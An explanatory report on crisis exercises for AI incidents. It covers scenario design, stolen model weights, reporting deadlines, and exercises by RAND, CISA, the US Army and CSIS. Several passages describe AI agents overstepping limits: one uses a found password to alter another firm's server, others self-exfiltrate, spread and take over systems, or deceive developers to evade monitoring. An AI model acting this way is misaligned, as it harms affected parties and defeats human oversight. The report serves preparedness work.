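# Using language models to write crisis exercises for AI incidents

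## What a crisis exercise is and what an AI incident can be

A crisis exercise is a planned rehearsal of the response to an invented emergency. Hospitals rehearse for plane crashes, and energy companies rehearse for cyberattacks. Participants learn of a fictional event, decide what they would do, and afterwards look at where their plans or judgement failed. AI companies and governments now hold such exercises on emergencies involving AI, and the research institute RAND and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have run some.

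Writing an exercise takes time and subject knowledge. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce a plausible script in minutes. It is much less clear whether the script is any good, or whether a model can run the exercise while people play it. Most of the direct evidence comes from cybersecurity, military and medical training, and results from a hospital or a network-defence course may not apply to an AI company.

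### Kinds of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their decisions without touching real systems. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants usually take roles such as chief security officer, receive messages about an unfolding crisis, and discuss how to respond within their organisation's rules. The exercise lasts a few hours or, at most, a few days, and requires only pen and paper. Organisers send more information than anyone can handle, to imitate the stress of an emergency. The format trains communication and coordination, not technical skill. A tabletop exercise can therefore reveal that nobody knows who may order a model's shutdown, but not whether the shutdown command works.

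For that, an organisation has to do something real. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their actual coordinating work at real speed, over their real phones and messaging systems, while the emergency outside the room stays imaginary. In a full-scale exercise, people and equipment move too. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, include a New York exercise in which 62 participants practised evacuating a hospital vertically, with 13 healthy volunteers as the patients. An AI company's equivalent might be to take a live service offline and time how long it takes. (Some emergency planners keep the word "drill" for practice of a single procedure, but in ordinary use it means the same as "exercise".)

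A wargame also differs in that the players' decisions change what happens next, and they often face an opponent who is making decisions too. Most tabletop exercises follow a fixed course. Of the eight papers in which Vykopal and colleagues found enough detail about the format, seven described a prepared series of messages that participants discuss one after another. An organisation can use a fixed course to test whether people know the plan, but it learns little about whether the plan would work against a thief who reacts to it. A wargame requires adjudication, which means somebody has to decide live what follows from each move. A language model that only writes scripts is of limited use for that.

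### How planners build a scenario

An exercise is built on a scenario, which is an invented situation and course of events. For example, a company might want to know whether its security staff would bring in the lawyers early enough. The planner invents a theft in which someone uses a stolen password to copy the company's newest model over a weekend. In the scenario, the theft leads to odd entries in the access logs, an offer on a criminal forum and questions from a ministry. Players learn of these events only through injects, which are pieces of information that reach them at set moments and force a decision.

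The timed script of injects is the events list, or, in planners' language, the master scenario events list. Three invented lines show how one works:

| Time | Inject | Recipient | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Automatic alert: a maintenance account sent several terabytes from the model store to an unknown address on Saturday night | Security duty officer | Cuts off the account, preserves the logs, calls the incident lead |
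| 09:40 | A journalist phones: "Is your new model for sale online?" | Press office | Confirms nothing, tells the incident lead within minutes |
| 11:15 | The cloud provider reports that part of Saturday's logs no longer exists | Incident lead and lawyer | Decide whether a suspicion is enough to start the legal reporting deadline |

The last column matters most for learning because it gives observers something to compare the players with. It can also do harm if the planner gets it wrong. A legal error in the third line, for example, would train people to miss a deadline. The column also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. One of the papers that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed criticises tabletop exercises for this assumption, since real emergencies are uncertain and often have no obvious solution. It favours having participants bring problems they have not solved. The objection applies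 strongly to AI incidents because few organisations have a tested response to them.

Crisis exercises usually have four roles. Planners write the scenario, and players respond to it. Control, which may be people or software, releases the injects and answers the players on behalf of the outside world. Evaluators watch and take notes. In a small tabletop exercise one person may do everything except play, but large exercises need many people. Mahdi and colleagues list a Tokyo drill with 58 players, 22 simulators, 13 instructors and 10 others, so 45 of the 103 people present were not players. Much of the appeal of automation is that it could reduce the number of non-players needed. Control can also spoil an exercise. Another study in the review by Vykopal and colleagues sorts facilitators' mistakes into errors of commission and omission, and software doing the same job could make both.

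Planners work in a cycle that begins with the objectives. Mahdi and colleagues recommend choosing participants to fit those objectives. Planners then prepare the scenario and the list of events, run the exercise and hold a debriefing. The after-action report records what the exercise showed and what should be fixed, and the next exercise should test the fixes.

Evaluation is the weak part of this cycle. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers on exercises in computing and engineering and selected 14. Only three of the 14 covered how to assess participants. Six covered the quality of the exercise, but none of those six reported using a specific research method to judge it. Mahdi and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on disaster exercises and also call for more rigorous evaluation. Anyone comparing machine-written exercises with human-written ones therefore lacks a well-measured standard for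 the human-written ones.

### Stolen model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model if they have enough computers. For a scenario about stolen weights, a planner can use the attacker descriptions in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for companies with the most advanced models. Its glossary describes a non-state attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no initial access to the target. It also lists disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models themselves as possible insider threats.

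The company's security staff are most likely to notice the theft, from an alert like the one at 09:00 above. A cloud provider, an intelligence service, or a stranger who sees the model for sale might notice first. The theft could also go unnoticed for weeks. Once the company knows, it can close the security hole and change its passwords, and police or intelligence agencies can pursue the thief.

A company can't take back stolen model weights. The same is true of ordinary stolen data, but the victim can usually make that data less useful, because banks can cancel cards and users can change passwords. Stolen weights keep working, and the company can't send a correction to the thief's copy. The thief can run the model without the company's monitoring, try to train away its safeguards, and pass on copies. Governments have the same difficulty. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen,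 2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. That power applies to companies that offer models in the EU. A thief with a copy on private servers has no reason to comply, so an exercise in which an official's recall order solves the problem would teach the wrong lesson.

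### An agent acting outside its instructions

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. For example, an agent that a company uses to repair code might encounter a locked system, find a password in an old file, log in to another firm's server and change settings there, all to finish its task. Real agents did comparable things in 2026.

Policy writers often call such cases "loss of control", a phrase that covers very different events. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical state in which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research found no agreed definition and proposed three degrees instead. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage,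 and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The repair agent case is a deviation. A planner should settle the degree before writing anything, because players have fewer options at each higher degree and none under strict loss of control.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also define warning levels that exercise writers could use to order their injects. The levels run from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems already in use, and level 3 covers several incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 adds measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. A scenario could open with one odd report from a customer and move up the levels, which would test how early the players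 notice the pattern.

The company's monitoring staff or a customer may be the first to notice the incident. So may the owner of the invaded server, who sees an intrusion and has no reason to suspect anything but a human hacker. Whoever operates the agent can usually stop it. Stix and colleagues concentrate on what an operator can control without understanding the model's inner workings: where the agent is deployed, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. Responders can quickly withdraw this access and these permissions if they know what the agent has. When a customer runs the agent on its own machines, the developer may have the knowledge needed to respond but depend on the customer to shut the agent down.

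An ordinary intrusion is the work of a person with a motive, but the cause of an AI incident may stay unclear for a long time. The agent may have pursued a goal that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. It may instead have hit a software fault or been given the wrong permissions, or an outsider may have fed it instructions. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Withdrawing the model everywhere makes sense if the model is at fault, but it is a serious mistake if the fault lies in one customer's settings. According to the Commission's chapter, information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the company learns of the incident.

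Most of the people who could settle the question work for the developer. An outside security firm can investigate a breached network, but only the developer has the training records, the unreleased versions and the staff who know how the model usually behaves. Officials therefore depend on the developer's account, and may not know what to ask. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that two tabletop exercises confirmed a gap in knowledge between AI laboratories and policymakers about the consequences of losing control.

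The theft and the rogue agent can also be one incident. The Commission's chapter uses the term "(self-)exfiltration" for the removal of weights from secure storage by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. At the start of the exercise, with only one alert to go on, players may have no way to tell whether a person or the model is responsible.

### Reporting duties that an exercise can rehearse

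In both incidents, the company must work out whom it has to tell and by when. An exercise can take real deadlines from three sets of rules, which differ more than a player might expect.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the developer of a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

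The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 24-hour rule and almost the same definitions, but its ordinary deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so companies that rehearse now are preparing for a future requirement.

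In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reprints, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the code of practice, not the article. The code is voluntary, but a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Under the code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

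| Rules | First report due | Are stolen weights reportable if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No, unless a catastrophe follows |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No, unless a catastrophe follows |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Yes, within 5 days |

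As the right-hand column shows, theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable in the two American states only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control only if it causes the same. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts even without injury if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The repair agent would probably fall outside both state laws, though this would be open to argument if it concealed its actions from its developer.

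Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, but a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody is hurt. A company that learns on Monday that a thief plans to use its model in an attack on Friday may therefore have no duty under that rule to warn anyone. An exercise can test whether the company would warn anyone anyway.

European law is also unclear about which AI incidents must be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Misjudging this is now riskier because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).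 The Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Players can rehearse the paperwork as well as the decision. California and New York require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of the model. The European first report is longer and includes the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. The Commission published a template for it in November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* notes. Control can give players that template while most of the facts are still missing. Under the code, they should still submit it on time and record what they do not know. Updates are then due at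 least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, so a one-day exercise has to jump forward in time to include them.

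## Exercises already run on AI crises

Officials, analysts and companies have run at least several dozen exercises on AI emergencies, using far fewer scenarios. RAND has run the largest series. CISA, the US Army and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, have run others, and AI companies hold their own in private. Where organisers name a scenario's authors, they credit research teams and partner institutions. Only CSIS reports giving an AI system a role.

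### RAND's two-hour format

RAND's "The Day After" method long predates the current worry about AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, players went through an exercise on cyber conflict six times between January and June 1995, and the method had already been used to study nuclear proliferation. The new series is about imagined crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition.

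*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a session works. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without having prepared. In most of the published American runs, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefs them on the crisis, they ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and make a recommendation to the president. They repeat these steps in a second turn, in which the crisis has usually become worse. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first recommendation. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

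The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario doesn't mention stays as it is today. RAND prepares both turns in advance, so a group that recommends war in the first turn gets essentially the same second turn as one that recommends patience. These sessions are tabletop exercises rather than wargames, because nobody has to work out the consequences of a decision, though RAND sometimes calls them games.

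RAND runs its exercises more to collect information from the players than to train them. Its analysts think the US government will probably make most of its AGI policy in response to particular crises rather than ahead of time, so it helps to know what people will want when a crisis arrives. Notetakers record which questions the group got stuck on, what capabilities it wished the government had and which plans it wished someone had already written. The analysts then compare the notes from several runs. Nobody scores the players, so the published findings list what experienced people wanted but don't show whether any of it would have worked.

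The short format makes the exercise easy to repeat. In a post written after the first report appeared in October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players a run. An undated RAND web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, gives a total of "hundreds" of simulations but doesn't give the number of scenarios.

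The two-hour length also severely limits what an exercise can include. Players have time to disagree about what to do, but not to experience a three-day wait for a log file or discover that the first expert briefing was wrong.

### An attack with no known attacker

The Robot Insurgency scenario comes closest to an agent acting outside its instructions, though it is far more extreme than a case where a repair agent enters another firm's server. Four groups played it over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is behind them. A week later, in the second turn, the government learns that autonomous AI agents carried out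 the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

RAND's research team designed the scenario and made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues do not mention a language model in any role. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven at the senior level RAND calls principals, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between runs. All 11 players in the fourth run came from government, while 11 of the 12 in the third were analysts, nine of them junior.

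The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent a Chinese attack elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further. A government can't easily move forces against China while working with it to secure networks. Players in all four runs therefore suggested investing in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly.

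RAND partly built this result into the scenario. The first turn withholds the attacker's identity, and players must decide, among other things, how to respond to that uncertainty, so they could be expected to ask who did it. The incompatibility of the responses is more informative, because it shows how damaging a wrong guess would be. A wrong guess also matters in ordinary AI incidents, though the stakes are lower. A company that mistakes a faulty agent for a human intruder may spend the first day looking for the intruder while the agent keeps running.

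Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres that might be compromised, and preparing plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. An AI company could hold a similar discussion about the first hour of an incident, covering which access it can withdraw before it knows the cause and which customers that would hurt.

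Every group wanted to switch off the systems most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. Players did not know which machines were vulnerable, or whether anybody could shut them down selectively. Lacking a better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies, some of them abroad, own most of what the players would have needed to switch off. A few players proposed physical shutdown switches because a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over the network.

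In a later RAND study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) recommend a modest remedy for part of this problem. They suggest that even small firms using AI should keep an inventory of where they use it, put a named executive in charge, and write procedures for a human override. They drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier literature, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the advice came from the exercises.

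In the second turn, all the groups wanted to strike back at the agent, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would also damage electronics the players were trying to save. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines, but others thought this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

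All four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, allies and the public. Players in only one run pointed out that the agent had probably compromised the phone and data networks that coordination would depend on. An AI company could easily make the same mistake if it keeps its incident plan on an internal chat system that its agent can read and write to. A planner can use one inject to test whether players notice the problem.

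The scenario has two weaknesses as preparation for an AI incident. It begins with deaths and nationwide disruption, near the top of the warning scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose, so it doesn't test whether anyone would notice the early signs. It also includes an announcement that settles the cause within a week, so players never have to act on a wrong answer, whereas real investigators may never get a definite one. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly, or can criticise a ready-made playbook. Comparing those runs with the first four could indicate whether the capabilities players wished for change anything.

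### Depending on what the developer discloses

The gap in knowledge between AI laboratories and policymakers recurs in RAND's other scenarios, including exercises where senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France encountered it in 2026. RAND Europe developed these exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They based the material on the *2026 International AI Safety Report*. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members over two turns, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

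In this scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government publicly supports the model's developer and has given it money. Officials have some power over the developer, but using it would mean acting against a company that their own government has promoted as a national asset. They also cannot independently assess how dangerous the model is, so they must rely on the developer's assessment, which may be biased.

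In the second turn, a competitor's model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it, and the officials' power over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use. This is the closest that any of the published RAND scenarios comes to stolen weights, since in both cases unknown people have copies that no one can recall. However, the scenario leaves out the early part of a theft, when someone has to notice that the files have been taken, decide whether to tell the police and work out who had access.

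Shamir and colleagues report that officials in all three countries argued about whether they faced a national crisis or a run of ordinary cybercrime, at the expense of responding. The players wanted triggers agreed in advance. They also found that specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence. They saw public funding and government contracts as a way to get more information from developers. They had to choose between sharing intelligence with small circles of trusted allies and sharing it with a wider group that might include adversaries.

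The two other scenarios with published results are further from the daily work of an AI company. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model designed, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players argued about whether AI makes biological weapons somewhat easier to get or changes the threat altogether, and about whether to restrict the models or go after the people misusing them.

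Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These would be just as useful against a natural virus, which suggests that once people are falling ill, the AI in the scenario matters less than the disease. A planner who wants players to deal with the model itself would have to set the scenario earlier, perhaps when a developer first notices a user asking for help with a pathogen.

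*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. American intelligence reports that China's leadership has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says that it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. Players had to judge technical claims from two parties with a motive to exaggerate. Those who feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players' views of how much time they had depended on what they took "AGI" to mean.

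Intelligence Rising, a strategic role-playing game about the future of AI, covers similar topics. Gruetzemacher (2024) lists themes that recur in play: international agreements emerge and then come under strain, cybersecurity in AI development proves critical, and unexpected crises change the course of events. The journal version by Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) presents the game as a way for participants to explore possible developments. Players can learn from the game why a theft of model weights might matter to a government, but practising the response to such a theft is a different task.

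In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. Participants from government, universities and business worked partly in small groups. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of the exercise.

### Sharing information across companies

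CISA's exercises concern the working level of a response, where security teams decide whom to call and what to tell them. The agency held the first on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and several small firms that specialise in securing AI. Anthropic and Google are not among the 13 companies CISA named, but its list ends with "other leading technology firms".

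Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants said an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. CISA was already preparing a playbook on how companies and agencies should work together after an AI security incident, and planned to publish it by the end of 2024, after a second exercise.

In that second exercise, CISA tested a draft of the playbook on AI companies and on critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their systems. The aims of both exercises, given in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, include examining how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and finding gaps in their plans. CISA also offers the scenarios to others as a resource. Most organisers don't, so planners have few other sources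 of human-written scripts to compare with a machine's.

CISA has published few findings, and its announcement of the first exercise consists largely of praise from the companies that took part. In *Thoughts*, a post on a personal blog, josephtlucas also approves of how CISA ran the exercise, but objects that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve. The blogger argues for asking what each organisation lacks and what would make taking part worthwhile for it. If a model's weights are stolen, for example, the developer may need to know which servers its cloud provider has seen the files pass through, while the provider may want to know whether it faces a lawsuit before it answers. An exercise could present both organisations with that conflict.

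American agencies have since turned to incidents caused by the AI itself. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents with rogue agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It is unclear whether the 2024 exercises influenced the list, but each practice could serve as the expected response to an inject.

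### AI agents as defenders and as the opponent

Players in the Robot Insurgency runs looked for a way to stop AI agents, while players in a US Army exercise discussed giving agents more freedom. On 27 April 2026, the Army brought 14 technology company executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise it called AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and that two of the 14 asked to remain unnamed. The Army's Office of the Principal Cyber Advisor hosted the exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

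The Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent organisation, designed the scenario and led the session. In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has turned into a cyber war against American military networks. The enemy's AI launches repeated waves of attacks and adapts to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a seminar rather than a wargame. Each executive in turn suggested how to handle the conflict, and officers and officials asked questions. None of the accounts mentions a language model, although the whole day was about AI.

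The Army mainly concluded that it needs a policy on how much risk to accept from its own agents, with more freedom for them in wartime than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that none of the 19 things he had written down was a product. The Army still plans to buy some existing AI tools based on the exercise and test them in two cyber defence units. According to ExecutiveGov, the testing will last 30 to 90 days, and the Army held an earlier exercise in 2025.

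Many of the players worked for companies that sell AI or security software, and a scenario in which humans are too slow helps sell both. Their advice may still be right, but the exercise was unlikely to show that agents with more freedom cause problems, because the scenario as described included none. A single inject in which a defending agent shuts down the wrong network would have partly tested the proposed policy.

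Unlike the other exercises, the one CSIS ran was a full wargame, with an AI agent playing the enemy. On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in summer 2027. Their opponent was Red Kraken, a custom agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken* doesn't name the underlying model.

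Each side in the exercise had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved information and AI, such as manipulated sensors and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI model will read). A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than the other side, so a defender who put one token on freight rail would lose it to an attacker who put four.

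In the first move, the lawmakers spread their tokens widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. In the second, the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs, and the agent attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and IT services the lawmakers had left exposed. In the third, the agent targeted undefended AI tools for planning shipments, corrupting the information that decisions relied on. CSIS concludes that a trained agent can imitate Beijing effectively and makes a game more realistic, and it recommends that Congress test draft laws against such agents.

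The exercise does not support a claim that strong. CSIS reports no comparison with a human expert in the same role, and no test of whether China specialists found the moves typical. The rules may also explain much of the result. CSIS says the agent responded to the defenders' choices, but in this kind of game an attacker who can see where the defence is thin can find the gap with arithmetic alone. The exercise does show that an AI agent can play the opponent for three moves in a game with busy, senior players. The crisis was a conflict between states in which AI systems were targets or tools, and no model escaped.

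### Rehearsing the political aftermath

Far less is known about exercises inside the AI companies, whose staff would be the first to deal with stolen weights or a misbehaving agent. The fullest account is *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), which reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for what follows a catastrophe. They expect the catastrophe to be a large cyberattack, most likely one that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of agents that escapes from an internal test or an outsider who finds an unexpected use for a model already on the market.

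The planning Curi describes is mostly about politics. The companies assume the public would turn on them and Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut AI down. They focus mainly on educating members of Congress, to shape the laws politicians will turn to after the first disaster. Many people in the industry told the reporter they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which sounds like a tabletop exercise. The company added that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The report doesn't include the number of exercises or players, the length of the exercises, any findings, who wrote the scenarios, or whether a language model helped write them. It is also unclear from OpenAI's statement whether its exercises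 cover the political planning or more practical questions, such as who may take a model offline at night.

Companies have good reasons to keep the details private, since a list of weak points in an incident plan would help a thief. One news story isn't enough to conclude that they rehearse only for hearings in Congress, and the political aftermath is also a legitimate subject for an exercise. But rehearsing an explanation to Congress gives a company no practice in cutting off an agent's access, and outsiders can't tell how well prepared any of the companies is to do that.

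### Many runs, few scenarios

The table lists who played and who wrote the scenarios. "None mentioned" is based on what the organisers or reporters have published about an exercise, which is usually a summary or a news story.

| Exercise | Sessions and length | Players | Author of the scenario | Part played by an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 of two hours | 50 officials and analysts | RAND's research team | None mentioned |
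| RAND, Viral Uplift | 10 of two hours | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | RAND's research team | None mentioned |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 of two hours | Number not given | RAND's research team | None mentioned |
| RAND Europe, FlowGPT | 3 of two turns | 15 to 20 senior officials each | RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila | None mentioned |
| CISA, June 2024 | 1 of four hours | More than 50 experts from agencies and companies | Not stated | None mentioned |
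| CISA, second exercise | 1, length not given | AI companies and infrastructure operators | Not stated | None mentioned |
| US Army, April 2026 | 1 of half a day | 14 executives, with officers and officials | Special Competitive Studies Project | None mentioned |
| CSIS, July 2026 | 1 of three moves | Members of two House committees | Not stated; CSIS led the exercise | Played China |
| AI companies | Not public | Company teams | Not public | Not public |

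The last column does not prove that people wrote every word. Organisers seldom describe how they draft a scenario, and someone on a research team may well have asked a chatbot for ideas without mentioning it. So these exercises can't serve as a purely human baseline for judging exercises written with a language model. The organisers also didn't publish any measurements of whether players later handled a real incident better.

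Most of the scenarios, including the one the companies expect, centre on a cyberattack. The players are usually senior officials or executives, and they usually have to decide what a government should do about a threat that is already large. Although the stories are very different, the players ask for much the same things: a quick way to find out what a model did, more information from its developer, and plans written before the crisis.

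Smaller and earlier incidents are much rarer in these exercises. None of the published descriptions includes a company discovering that someone has copied its model weights, although CISA's first exercise did involve the compromise of an AI system. None begins with a single odd report from a customer whose agent has changed settings on another firm's server. None of the findings cover the reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU, or the long period after the first day when a company has to decide whether it can safely switch a model back on. All of these exercises are discussions or games played with tokens. None of the organisers describes players withdrawing an agent's permissions on a working system to see how long it takes.

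Repeating scenarios does little to fill these gaps. The 23 RAND sessions in the table used four scenarios, and Girven's 52 runs used nine, or almost six runs each. Playing one scenario many times helps RAND separate what every group asked for from what preoccupied one talkative player, but it does not increase coverage, the share of possible kinds of incident that a set of scenarios includes. Four more runs of Robot Insurgency would show more about how officials react to a catastrophe with no known attacker, but not how a security team handles a missing log. A language model that could write good scenarios with little effort would be most useful for these neglected cases, if someone thinks to request them.

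## How a language model writes an exercise scenario

*Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) reports that an outside security firm typically charges $30,000 to $50,000 for a tabletop exercise. This figure is rough because it rests on a single 2023 article, which the paper also cites for costs "often in excess of $50,000". CISA's guidance, which Hays and White follow, suggests at least three months of planning. Many companies therefore hold an exercise at most twice a year.

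Writing takes up only part of those three months. CISA's procedure also includes a meeting on objectives, three further planning meetings and the invitations, and somebody has to find a few hours when the lawyers, the security staff and a senior executive are all free. A language model can do little about that, but it could shorten the drafting. *Exploring Large Language Models for Collaborative Scenario Development in Simulation-Based Military Training* (van Oijen, Bellucci and Amghane) reports that drafting a new military simulation scenario in the Netherlands takes days or sometimes weeks. Neither paper measured how much time a model saved.

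Misunderstandings take up some of the drafting time. In the Dutch organisations, instructors knew what the trainees needed and scenario builders knew the simulation software, but the builders often knew too little about the military operations, so drafts went back and forth. An AI company could have a similar problem, because a good scenario needs both its lawyers' knowledge of the reporting deadlines and its security staff's knowledge of what the logs record.

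Planners still do most of the work on tailored cyber exercises by hand, according to *Exploring a comprehensive approach to customize cyber exercises* (Pfaller, Skopik and colleagues, 2025). *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) lists model-written scenarios and injects as future work, but the Czech training platform KYPO has already used ChatGPT while preparing and running an exercise for the power company ČEZ, according to KYPO's *Resilient and Ready*.

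### Asking for everything at once

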